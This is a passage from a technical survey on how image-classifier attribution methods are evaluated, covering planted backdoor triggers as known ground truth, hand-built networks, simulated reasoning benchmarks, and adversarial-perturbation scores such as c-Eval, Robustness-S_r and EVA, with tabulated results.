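$$\tilde{x}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\Delta.$$

Values of $M$ between 0 and 1 make the trigger semi-transparent. The stamped training images vary in content and share only the trigger and the planted label, so the network has to learn the trigger to classify them. An optimised patch offers less control, because the optimisation determines its pattern and the patch may work in one place but not in another.

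### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin, Lee and Celik planted triggers in 36 networks, which used the VGG16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet design. AlexNet is older and less accurate than the other two. Eighteen networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom right corner or at random. The other 18 had eight small triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape, and each trigger made the network choose a different class.

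The single triggers worked on 98% to 100% of photographs when placed in the corner and on 82% to 100% when placed at random positions. After the poisoning, ResNet-50 classified 68% to 77% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76% before. AlexNet's accuracy fell more, from 57% to between 42% and 50%.

For each of the seven methods, the researchers ran an edge detector on the attribution map and drew the smallest rectangle containing all the detected edges. They measured the intersection over union of this rectangle and the trigger. They also replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with those from the clean photograph and recorded how often the network returned to the correct class, which they call the recovering rate.

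The table gives the overlap and then the recovering rate for five of the methods, with single triggers in random positions.

| Network | Trigger side | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20 pixels | 0.53, 92% | 0.23, 51% | 0.55, 82% | 0.37, 68% | 0.36, 93% |
| | 40 pixels | 0.46, 89% | 0.42, 58% | 0.62, 86% | 0.27, 45% | 0.35, 89% |
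| | 60 pixels | 0.47, 84% | 0.23, 22% | 0.70, 91% | 0.10, 9% | 0.42, 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 pixels | 0.27, 45% | 0.17, 97% | 0.51, 85% | 0.68, 92% | 0.31, 98% |
| | 40 pixels | 0.40, 55% | 0.63, 91% | 0.60, 82% | 0.20, 32% | 0.43, 98% |
| | 60 pixels | 0.49, 71% | 0.40, 47% | 0.65, 87% | 0.11, 15% | 0.43, 69% |
| AlexNet | 20 pixels | 0.57, 88% | 0.02, 44% | 0.08, 36% | 0.36, 78% | 0.39, 91% |
| | 40 pixels | 0.67, 94% | 0.26, 61% | 0.54, 73% | 0.28, 62% | 0.36, 88% |
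| | 60 pixels | 0.74, 98% | 0.15, 40% | 0.57, 69% | 0.23, 55% | 0.42, 64% |

No method led on all three networks. The plain gradient was the best of the five on AlexNet at the two larger trigger sizes but mediocre on ResNet-50. Occlusion did badly with large triggers in random positions. Lin, Lee and Celik attribute this to its fixed grid of window positions, which a randomly placed trigger rarely lines up with.

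Like the Impact Score, the recovering rate doesn't penalise large regions, so it can be high even when the overlap is low. With the smallest trigger on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a recovering rate of 97% but an overlap of only 0.17. If Grad-CAM's rectangle always contained the whole trigger, the rectangle covered about 2,350 pixels on a typical image, nearly six times the trigger's area.

### Whether LIME finds the whole trigger

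Lin, Lee and Celik conclude that LIME is the only one of the seven methods that can uncover the entire trigger. LIME has the highest average recovery over the 18 single-trigger networks, at 82%, followed by the plain gradient at 74%. But its average overlap is 0.43, behind Guided Grad-CAM (0.51), Guided Backpropagation (0.49) and the plain gradient (0.46). With that average, LIME could have matched the trigger perfectly on at most 43% of images. It may well have done so often, as the researchers say, but it did not do so reliably.

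LIME also had the best recovering rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers. Some of those results come from very few images. For differently shaped triggers in random positions, all seven methods' rates are multiples of a quarter on VGG16 and of a seventh on ResNet-50, which suggests that only four and seven images were counted, respectively.

LIME did well here but came last on adversarial patches. This may be because a plain square trigger is likely to fall within only one or a few superpixels and so stay intact in many of LIME's altered copies. Results from the eight-trigger networks give this explanation some support, since LIME's overlap was higher for triggers that differed in colour than for those that differed in texture or shape.

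### Why restoring original pixels helps

Replacing the whole trigger with pixels from the clean photograph gives an ordinary photograph of the kind the network was trained on. The network was also trained on stamped photographs, so neither image is unusual for it. If the decision changes back, the tester can be fairly confident that removing the trigger caused it.

Only images with part of the trigger left in them are unfamiliar to the network. If a method marks two thirds of a square, the restored image contains a strip of trigger that the network never saw in training, and the network's response to it may be arbitrary. Lin, Lee and Celik show an AlexNet example in which the marked region matched the trigger almost perfectly, yet the leftover pixels were enough to keep the decision wrong. The image therefore did not count toward the method's recovering rate, even though the method had found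 nearly the whole cause.

### BackX

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, developed this approach into a benchmark called BackX. They start from four criteria for a good test:

- The model stays the same throughout the test, which rules out retraining it for each method.
- The altered images stay close to the training images.
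- The tester knows the correct attribution.
- The score responds to any change in the attribution map.

BackX scores 3.5 out of 4 in its own paper's ratings, and the other benchmarks score 2 to 3. It loses half a point because partly restored images can still be somewhat unfamiliar to the model.

The test has five steps. The tester retrains a normal network on partly poisoned data, runs it on clean and stamped images, and has each method explain the planted class. The tester then restores the highest-ranked $k$ percent of pixels from the clean image and scores the result. If $S^{(k)}$ is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the restored image is

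$$\hat{x}=\tilde{x}\odot(1-S^{(k)})+x\odot S^{(k)}.$$

One score is the share of restored images that the network still assigns to the planted class, where lower is better. Another is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method marked. A third combines the recovery of the original class $y$ with the suppression of the planted class $t$:

$$\left(\frac{f_y(\hat{x})-f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x)-f_y(\tilde{x})}\right)^2+\left(\frac{f_t(\tilde{x})-f_t(\hat{x})}{f_t(\tilde{x})-f_t(x)}\right)^2.$$

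Suppose a "boat" trigger lowers the heron photograph's score for "heron" from 4 to 1 and raises its score for "boat" from 0.5 to 8. After the restoration, the heron score is 3, regaining two thirds of its loss, and the boat score is 2, losing 80% of its gain. The result is the sum of the squares of these fractions, $0.44+0.64=1.08$. Restoring the whole trigger would give 2. Yang and colleagues include both classes because a method could pick pixels that disrupt the planted class without bringing back the original one.

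### The objection to the 2020 study

Yang and colleagues object that the 2020 study doesn't ensure that the trigger alone changed the decision. This objection is weak for most of the study's single-trigger networks, because the trigger worked on nearly every photograph regardless of content. The objection is stronger for AlexNet with differently shaped triggers in the corner. Those triggers worked on only 36% of photographs, and the rest of the picture probably helped when they did.

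BackX reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Its main trigger is a semi-transparent watermark, which worked on 98.7% to 100% of ImageNet photographs across several levels of visibility. The second objection is stronger. Yang and colleagues point out that overlap between regions is a crude measure, and that a rectangle drawn around a map discards all the detail inside it. BackX ranks individual pixels instead.

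### Signs, outputs and the BackX ranking

A method's BackX score depends partly on the tester's choices, such as whether to rank pixels by their signed scores or by absolute values. As with ROAR, a signed ranking puts pixels with negative scores near the bottom even if they matter, so using absolute values improved the scores of all three gradient methods on all three datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs). Grad-CAM's results hardly changed. The effect on Integrated Gradients and its relatives depended on the dataset and was smaller for darker images.

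The other choice is whether to explain the class score or the probability. Grad-CAM and FullGrad, a related method, did better with probabilities, while the Integrated Gradients family did better with class scores. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues then gave each family the settings that suited it, although their main text and appendix differ on which output they used for the Integrated Gradients family. Their results show each family near its best, but someone using default settings may get worse results.

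They compared nine methods and found differences between families, with no fixed order from first to ninth:

| Family | Methods | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM | Best on CIFAR-10; SmoothGrad among the best at locating triggers |
| Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, IG-Uniform, AGI, LPI | Best on traffic signs and the most stable across datasets; AGI among the best at locating triggers |
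| CAM | Grad-CAM, FullGrad | Generally behind the other two families |

IG-Uniform, AGI and LPI differ from Integrated Gradients mainly in their reference images. All nine methods were better at suppressing the planted class than at restoring the original one. Triggers that were more visible were no easier to find, which suggests that the methods were not simply highlighting high-contrast areas.

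Yang and colleagues left LIME, SHAP and occlusion out of BackX because they considered them unreliable and slow, so the benchmark can't be used to check LIME's lead in the 2020 study. They also left out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for violating theoretical requirements. Because BackX has known answers, testing these two methods on it would have been a good way to find out whether those violations matter in practice.

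### Making other evidence useless

A network trained with a planted trigger must use it, since the rest of a stamped photograph points to a different class. Other datasets with planted features don't always force the network to use them. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an earlier test that paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and assumed that the network used only the background. A network they trained on the same data was accurate with the background alone, but also with the animal alone.

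To solve this, they took photographs of two similar bird species, relabelled each photograph by a coin toss, and added a watermark, blur or other change to all images with one of the labels. The birds then carried no information about the label, so a network could be accurate only by relying on the added change.

They trained 100 such networks and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. A correct map should put nearly all of its attribution in the area where the change can appear. SHAP did best of five methods, with 69% of its attribution in that area. The area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have put 40% of its attribution there.

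Zhou and colleagues also point out that a network can use the absence of a feature. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the network may use only the top edge to tell them apart. For an image with the bottom watermark, a map that marks the empty top edge would then be correct, so the tester should accept marks in either place.

### Grids with separate outputs

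Another approach prevents part of the image from affecting the output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) introduced a test called DiFull that arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid. The network processes each photograph separately and computes its class scores with a separate classification head, the final part of the network. A method that explains the top left output should therefore assign no attribution to the other three photographs. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter, so a uniform map scores 0.25.

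The researchers put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to detect methods that mark anything resembling the class. Grad-CAM marked both photographs, although only one could affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau found the same failure with their partly blind classifier. LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradients over the grid, avoided this failure.

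Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation were nearly perfect, and occlusion also did well. RISE did poorly, which Rao and colleagues attribute to its random masks, because irrelevant pixels often share a mask with relevant ones. The scoring rule also counts against RISE, because RISE gives an irrelevant pixel roughly the average output over all masks instead of zero. Even a map that ranks every pixel correctly would therefore put some attribution in the wrong quarters.

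The gradient methods pass DiFull automatically, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. DiFull also doesn't check whether they mark the right pixels within the correct quarter. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient. When they gave the grid to a network with one shared output, most of the gradient methods spread their attribution almost evenly over the four photographs. That doesn't prove these maps wrong, because the other photographs could now affect the output.

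### Networks with hand-set weights

A network that must use a planted object may still use only part of it, such as the corners of a square. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the problem with two training images, each containing one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images perfectly but had learned to use only the objects near the edge, and it did no better than chance with the central objects alone. Two images are an extreme case, but they show that perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses everything the tester planted.

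Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours, counts the pixels of each colour, and chooses the most common one. To recognise the whole number $N$ in a colour channel, it uses the units

$$I_{>i}(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(v-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-i-1)\bigr),$$

$$I_N(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_{>N-1}(v)-I_{>N}(v)\bigr).$$

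For $N=5$, the result is 1 if $v$ is 5 and 0 if $v$ is any other whole number. A pixel counts as a given colour only if its red, green and blue values all match. Every pixel of the winning colour contributes equally to the answer, and every pixel of a competing colour counts against it, so the correct map is known, including the sign of each contribution.

No method recovered this map completely. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation found most of the supporting pixels but missed those that counted against the answer. LIME's results depended heavily on how the software divided the image into superpixels. Integrated Gradients was much more precise when its reference was the true background, a very dark grey, than when it was black, though a person could hardly see the difference.

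The designed network also makes it possible to test the tests. Zhang and colleagues built a version that responds unpredictably to colours outside its design, which imitates a trained network's response to unfamiliar inputs. They then compared the rankings from three removal tests with the ranking from the known answer:

| Test | Rank correlation, normal version | Rank correlation, unpredictable version |
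|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made all three tests less accurate. The insertion test's ranking was not reliable even without such inputs, and with them it was unrelated to the correct ranking.

### Simulated reasoning with several objects

In the tests so far, the cause is usually a single region. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) studied networks that combine evidence from several places. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images that can contain a letter, a large box and a small box in random positions. In one setting, if the large box is present, the class depends on whether the small box is also present. If the large box is absent, the class depends on whether the letter is A or B.

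The researchers trained a network for each of seven such rules, two simple and five complex. They checked each network on new images with every combination of objects that its rule covered, including pairs of images that differed in only one object. A method succeeded on a combination if it put more than half of its attribution on the objects that mattered.

With simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution did not. Adding irrelevant objects to an image drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same. With complex rules, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP only just reached the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination under a complex rule, and it did so for just one rule.

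The scoring is somewhat harsh on methods tested with the complex rules. When the large box is present and the small one is missing, the small box's absence decides the class. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar count only the large box as relevant, so a method loses credit for marking the empty background, where the network has to check for the small box. But this can't explain all the failures, since many methods also put a lot of attribution on objects that had no effect on the answer.

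### Whether the results carry over to ordinary networks

These tests are worth taking seriously, in part because networks with triggers have the same architecture as ordinary ones and are nearly as accurate. In BackX, accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 72.4% to between 71.3% and 71.7%. Rao and colleagues also repeated their grid test with the photographs only partly disconnected, which is closer to normal use, and got similar results. Developers usually present attribution methods as suitable for a whole class of networks, so Zhang and colleagues argue that a clear failure on one network in the class refutes that claim.

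Manipulation may still change what a method has to explain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that networks with triggers process stamped images differently in their hidden layers, and they leave the effect on attribution methods to future work. A trigger is also an unusually strong and compact cause, like an adversarial patch. The SMERF results suggest that this matters, because methods that handled one relevant object often failed with two. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar found that the worst results got even worse when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. They regard their scores as a rough upper limit for realistic cases.

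Hand-built networks are further from normal use. AttributionLab's colour detector responds fully to one exact value and not at all to the next value up or down. The gradient at such a sharp peak is a poor guide to the pixel's importance, and trained networks may have few such peaks. Zhang and colleagues accept that results from hand-built networks alone might be biased, and offer their test only as a way to catch faulty methods.

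Finding a known cause is also easier than discovering an unknown one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on planted artefacts and found that explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the artefact was something like a background blur. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a network relied on an artefact when it didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, compares explanations from networks with and without such a reliance and concludes that some methods may reveal an unknown artefact. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes using gradients and Integrated Gradients to find networks with hidden triggers, but notes that triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the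 maps for object detection or image segmentation.

These tests are therefore better evidence of how a method can fail on ordinary networks than of how methods would rank on them. Grad-CAM can mark regions that can't affect the output because of its formula, so this can happen in an ordinary network too. SmoothGrad's good results with watermarks on small images give much less reason to prefer it for chest X-rays. A tester could check part of the difference between networks with and without a planted trigger by training one copy of each and comparing their maps for the same clean photographs. If the maps differed much more than those of two ordinary copies, the trigger would have changed more than the network's response to stamped images.

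## Scoring explanations with small adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation can change a classifier's decision without visibly changing the image. It alters many pixel values very slightly, in a pattern chosen to make the network pick another class. Unlike a visible patch, it usually spreads over the whole image.

Some tests score explanations with small adversarial perturbations. They restrict which pixels may change and measure how large the change must be to alter the network's decision, whereas the minimal-subset test counts pixels. These tests don't remove any pixels, so they need no replacement values.

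### Holding the marked pixels fixed

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, reason that if a method has marked the pixels that matter, it should be hard to change the decision without touching them. Let $e$ be the set of marked pixels and $y$ the network's decision for image $x$. The c-Eval score is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision and leaves the marked pixels alone:

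$$c(e)=\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0\ \text{ for } i\in e.$$

The size $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A larger score is better.

Marking more pixels never lowers the score, and marking the whole image makes it infinite. Vu and colleagues therefore compare only regions of similar size, usually 10% of the image. Some photographs also need less change than others before the model classifies them differently, so the researchers often divide $c(e)$ by $c(\emptyset)$, the smallest change when every pixel can be altered.

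Nobody can compute the smallest change exactly for a large network, so the researchers search for it with an adversarial attack. On a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog, LIME's region scored 0.630, slightly better than the 0.615 for an equally large square in the centre, though the square may have covered part of the dog too.

A more useful check varied the number of altered copies that LIME used. More copies make LIME's explanation less random, so they should raise its c-Eval score. On one photograph divided into 100 segments, the score rose as the number of copies increased from 100 to 1,000 and then to 4,000, with little further gain at 10,000. A developer could plot the score against the number of copies to decide how many are enough.

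### Changing only the marked pixels

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, add the opposite test. If the marked pixels matter, a small change to those pixels alone should be enough. For any set of pixels $S$, they define

$$\epsilon^*_S=\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p\quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0\ \text{ for } i\notin S.$$

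Let $S_r$ be the set of marked pixels. Robustness-$S_r$ is $\epsilon^*_{S_r}$, where only marked pixels may change, and lower values are better. Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ allows changes only to unmarked pixels, and higher values are better. With $p=2$, which both teams used, Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ is the same quantity as c-Eval.

Hsieh and colleagues mark the top 5% of pixels, then 10%, and so on up to 45%. They plot the smallest change for each region size and take the area under the curve.

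They also describe a targeted version, in which the model must assign the changed image to a particular class. For a handwritten 7 with 9 as the target, the pixels that matter are at the upper left, where extra white would close the loop. If the target is 2, they are at the lower right, where a 2 has a horizontal stroke.

### An example with an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest change has a simple formula. If the difference between the two class scores is $m(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$ and is positive, the decision changes when $m$ reaches zero. The cheapest way to get there is to move each free pixel in proportion to its weight, which gives

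$$\epsilon^*_S=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}}.$$

Suppose a classifier tells a handwritten 4 from a 9 using four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white:

$$m=f_4-f_9=-12x_1+4x_2+3x_3+0x_4-4.1.$$

Pixel 1 lies in the gap at the top of the 4, and making it white would turn the digit into a 9. For an image with pixel values 0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, $m$ is 1 and the decision is "4". If all four pixels can change, the smallest adversarial change is $1/13\approx0.077$. The table shows the results when a method marks a single pixel.

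| Marked pixel | Smallest change with that pixel fixed (higher is better) | Smallest change to that pixel alone (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.077 | None works |

Both scores are better when an explanation marks pixel 1. A deletion test that replaces pixels with black would measure no effect from pixel 1, because it is already black. The test would rank pixel 2 first, because blacking it out would lower $m$ to −2.6 and change the decision. Hsieh and colleagues proved more generally that a pixel that already equals the replacement value can't affect a deletion or insertion score, however important it is. Their example is a black dog, which a method can leave out without worsening its score if the test replaces pixels with black.

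In this linear case, the two robustness scores must agree for marked sets of equal size, because they satisfy

$$\frac{1}{c(\emptyset)^2}=\frac{1}{c(e)^2}+\frac{1}{(\epsilon^*_e)^2}.$$

For pixel 1, this is $169=25+144$. Vu and colleagues found that the equation held approximately on Inception-v3, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and suggest that such networks behave almost linearly near many images. Their published example uses only one photograph, so it is weak evidence for that claim.

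### Rankings on the two scores

Hsieh and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 images from each dataset. The first number in each pair in the table is the area with the marked pixels fixed, where higher is better. The second is the area with only the marked pixels changing, where lower is better.

| Method | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 / 82.8 | 31.6 / 44.0 |
| Plain gradient | 88.0 / 91.7 | 27.1 / 45.5 |
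| Integrated Gradients | 86.0 / 92.0 | 26.0 / 46.3 |
| Expected Gradients | 93.2 / 91.1 | 26.9 / 48.8 |
| SHAP | 75.5 / 101.5 | 18.3 / 60.0 |
| Leave-one-out (a form of occlusion) | 74.1 / 104.4 | 22.3 / 58.5 |
| Meaningful perturbations | 78.6 / 176.6 | 21.6 / 158.0 |
| Random | 64.4 / 193.8 | 18.0 / 56.1 |

Greedy-AS is the researchers' own method. It builds the marked set in steps. At each step, it runs attacks on many random sets of pixels and adds the pixels that help most. Its first place is unsurprising because it optimises these scores directly.

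The plain gradient's good results are more surprising. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it does well because it uses no reference image. A more direct explanation is that the test and the gradient both measure sensitivity to small changes. In the linear example, the best possible ranking is by the size of the weights, and the plain gradient returns exactly those weights.

On ImageNet, a random ranking of pixels comes last when the marked pixels stay fixed, but it beats SHAP, leave-one-out and meaningful perturbations when only the marked pixels change. The meaningful perturbations method marks smooth, compact areas. An attack may succeed more easily by changing random pixels from all over the photograph than by changing neighbouring pixels that carry similar information.

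Hsieh and colleagues' results for SHAP also conflict with those of Vu and colleagues, although both teams tested it on MNIST. In the published version of *c-Eval* (2021), SHAP's scores are exceptionally high, partly because it marked the black gap at the top of a 4, which other methods missed. Hsieh and colleagues found that SHAP did much worse than the plain gradient on essentially the same score. The two teams used different networks, attacks and region sizes, and perhaps different versions of SHAP, so the cause is unclear.

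Vu and colleagues judged c-Eval partly by whether its rankings agreed with earlier ones, including some based on human judgement. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, such agreement may show that the score rewards plausible explanations rather than faithful ones.

### When the search for a change fails

An attack can find a change that alters the decision, but it can't rule out a smaller one. The size of the change it finds is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum. A weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

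A poor search makes an explanation look better when the marked pixels are fixed, because a large minimum then counts in its favour, but makes it look worse when only the marked pixels change.

The error can also differ between explanations of the same image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack, changes every free pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the original class's score. In the four-pixel example, it needs a change of 0.091 when all pixels are free, about 19% more than the true minimum. With pixel 1 fixed, it needs 0.202, 1% more than the true minimum for that case. Using FGSM instead of the true minimums therefore lowers the normalised score for marking pixel 1 from 2.6 to 2.2.

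Vu and colleagues noticed a related problem with their strongest attack. Many methods mark the pixels with the largest gradients, and blocking those pixels can slow the search considerably. They rewrote the attack to search only over the free pixels, but they compared methods using two other attacks that take less computation. For LIME's region on the dog photograph, these two attacks needed changes of 1.31 and 0.98, compared with 0.63 for the strongest attack. Across 30 explanations, however, these two attacks' scores correlated strongly with the strongest attack's, which gives some support for using them to rank methods.

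Testers can reduce the problem by running several attacks from different starting points and keeping the smallest change. They should also report how often every attack failed.

### Verified bounds in EVA

In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues present EVA, an attribution method that replaces the attack search with calculated limits on what the network can output. EVA starts with the range of values each pixel may take, then calculates the range each unit could produce, through the network to the class scores.

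For a set $B$ of allowed perturbations, Fel and colleagues define the adversarial overlap as the largest lead that any other class could gain over the original class $c$:

$$\mathrm{AO}(x,B)=\max_{\delta\in B,\ c'\neq c}\bigl[f_{c'}(x+\delta)-f_c(x+\delta)\bigr].$$

EVA calculates an upper bound on this by subtracting the lowest possible score of the original class from the highest possible score of each other class. If the bound is zero or less, no perturbation in $B$ can put another class ahead, which a failed attack cannot prove.

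The importance of a group of pixels $u$ is the fall in this bound when those pixels have to stay fixed:

$$\mathrm{EVA}(u)=\overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x,B)-\overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x,B_u).$$

In the four-pixel example, suppose each pixel may move by up to 0.1. The lead of "4" can then fall from 1 to −0.9, so the overlap is 0.9. With pixel 1 fixed, the lead can fall only to 0.3, so the overlap is −0.3. Pixel 1's score is the difference between the two overlaps, 1.2. Pixels 2, 3 and 4 score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.

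Fel and colleagues proved a link between this kind of score and Robustness-$S_r$. Suppose there is a single closest image that the network classifies differently, and $B$ is just large enough to include it. Every pixel that differs in that image then gets a positive score, and every other pixel gets zero. Once a ranking includes all the differing pixels, an attack can reach the closest image, and no other ranking can do better from that point on.

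The guarantee has two limitations. First, the closest such image may differ from the original in nearly every pixel, and then the proof does not cover the top of the ranking, where explanations are most useful. In the example, it differs in three pixels out of four. Second, the proof applies to the exact overlap, whereas EVA subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result can be higher or lower than the true difference.

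The bounds are hard to calculate for large networks. On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges up to VGG16's penultimate layer by sampling perturbations, and used verified bounds only after that. This version has no guarantee. The table gives Robustness-$S_r$, where lower is better, and the approximate time for 100 ImageNet explanations:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time on ImageNet |
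|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.612 | 50 hours |
| EVA | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.758 | 1.8 hours |
| Plain gradient | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.769 | 0.4 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.074 | 0.154 | 0.813 | 8 seconds |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.385 | 0.818 | 20 minutes |

Fel and colleagues point out that Greedy-AS has an advantage because it uses the same attack as the test. The plain gradient again does well and comes very close to EVA in a tiny fraction of the time. EVA has stronger results on other measures, including the best deletion and insertion scores of all the methods tested on MNIST, though both were worse when Fel and colleagues used looser bounds.

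Greedy-AS had the worst insertion score of 11 methods on ImageNet in Fel and colleagues' study, at 0.047, but the best in Hsieh and colleagues' study. The two studies used different networks, and Fel and colleagues ran Greedy-AS with fewer samples and larger steps. At least in their version, Greedy-AS scored very well on robustness even though the network could recognise little in the pixels the method ranked highest.

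### Undoing a perturbation pixel by pixel

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) replace the insertion test's empty starting image with an adversarial one. They use FGSM to add or subtract 1 at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, which lowers the probability of the original class. They then restore the original values in the order given by the attribution map. With a good map, the probability recovers quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

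The researchers tested 14 attribution methods and two baselines, an edge detector and random numbers. They used five convolutional networks on each of three datasets: ImageNet, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays. These are some of the averages over all 15 combinations:

| Map | Undoing the perturbation (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.295 |
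| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.321 |
| ReciproCAM (a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM) | 0.495 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.488 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.332 |
| Random numbers | 0.281 | 0.302 |

In the new test, random numbers came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. With deletion, random numbers came last in only two, and on average they beat Grad-CAM. The new test's rankings agreed somewhat better across datasets and networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for insertion on a blurred image and 0.24 for deletion. The lead over blurred insertion is small compared with how widely the correlations varied between pairs.

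Nieradzik and colleagues exclude images on which the attack fails, so that these failures don't count as robustness. A stronger attack raised the success rate on the chest X-rays from 95.8% to 100% without changing the ranking.

They conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method currently available, but the test seems to favour gradients by design. If $L$ is the loss that the attack increases, restoring pixel $i$ lowers it by approximately

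$$\epsilon\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change, the same for every pixel. The best order is therefore close to a ranking by gradient size. Neither the baseline checks nor the consistent rankings rule out this bias. The stronger attack follows gradients too, so it is not an independent check.

It is also debatable whether the altered images resemble the network's training data. Nieradzik and colleagues compare the change to a slight adjustment in brightness, and an image's histogram looks almost the same afterwards. But they note that many other patterns of the same size, such as subtracting 1 everywhere, don't affect the output. The attack works because of its specific pattern, which ordinary training photographs are unlikely to contain. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) makes a similar objection to perturbation tests in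 general, including Robustness-$S_r$, because nobody can guarantee that the altered images stay within the range of the training data.

More fundamentally, the pixels that are easiest to exploit may not be the ones the decision depends on. They do seem to be the same for an absent stroke in a 4. But suppose an invisible pattern in the reeds can change the network's answer from "heron" to "crane", while removing the reeds changes nothing. The reeds are then a weak point of the network, but the "heron" classification may not depend on them.

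### Changing the explanation but not the decision

Small perturbations can also change an attribution map without changing the decision. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) showed that an attacker needs only the network's outputs and explanations to do this. The attacker finds the class that the network ranks second for a photograph, then takes an image that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. The attacker uses the same attribution method to identify that image's most important pixels and blends them faintly into the original photograph.

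On ImageNet, the attack often drastically changed the maps from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, while the model's confidence in the original class changed by only a few percentage points on average. A vision transformer's maps changed more than ResNet-18's, although its confidence usually changed less. On ResNet-18, random noise changed the maps almost as much as the attack did in many settings.

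Pesce and colleagues add up the differences at individual pixels, so a fine, noisy map can score as very different even if it still marks the same object. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, found almost the opposite result with a coarser measure. Two attacks lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.94% to 58.73% and 45.50%, but the overlap between its Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME explanations and the outlines of the objects hardly changed. An overlap score can stay the same even when the decision changes, since an explanation of the wrong class may still mark the object.

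A map can change and still be correct, because two networks, or one network on two nearly identical images, can reach the same answer from different evidence. A tester could check whether the evidence changed by running a removal test with both maps on both images. If each map scored best on its own image, the network's use of the pixels probably changed. If the original map scored best on both, the perturbation probably caused the attribution method to produce a wrong map.

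Deletion and robustness tests don't recalculate the map after altering the image, so these shifts don't directly affect their scores. The shifts matter more when a tester compares maps from before and after a change, such as adding a patch to a photograph. Part of the difference between the maps may come from the method's instability instead of the patch. The tester can estimate that part by adding harmless noise to the same photographs and measuring how much the maps change.

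## Rankings from large comparisons of methods

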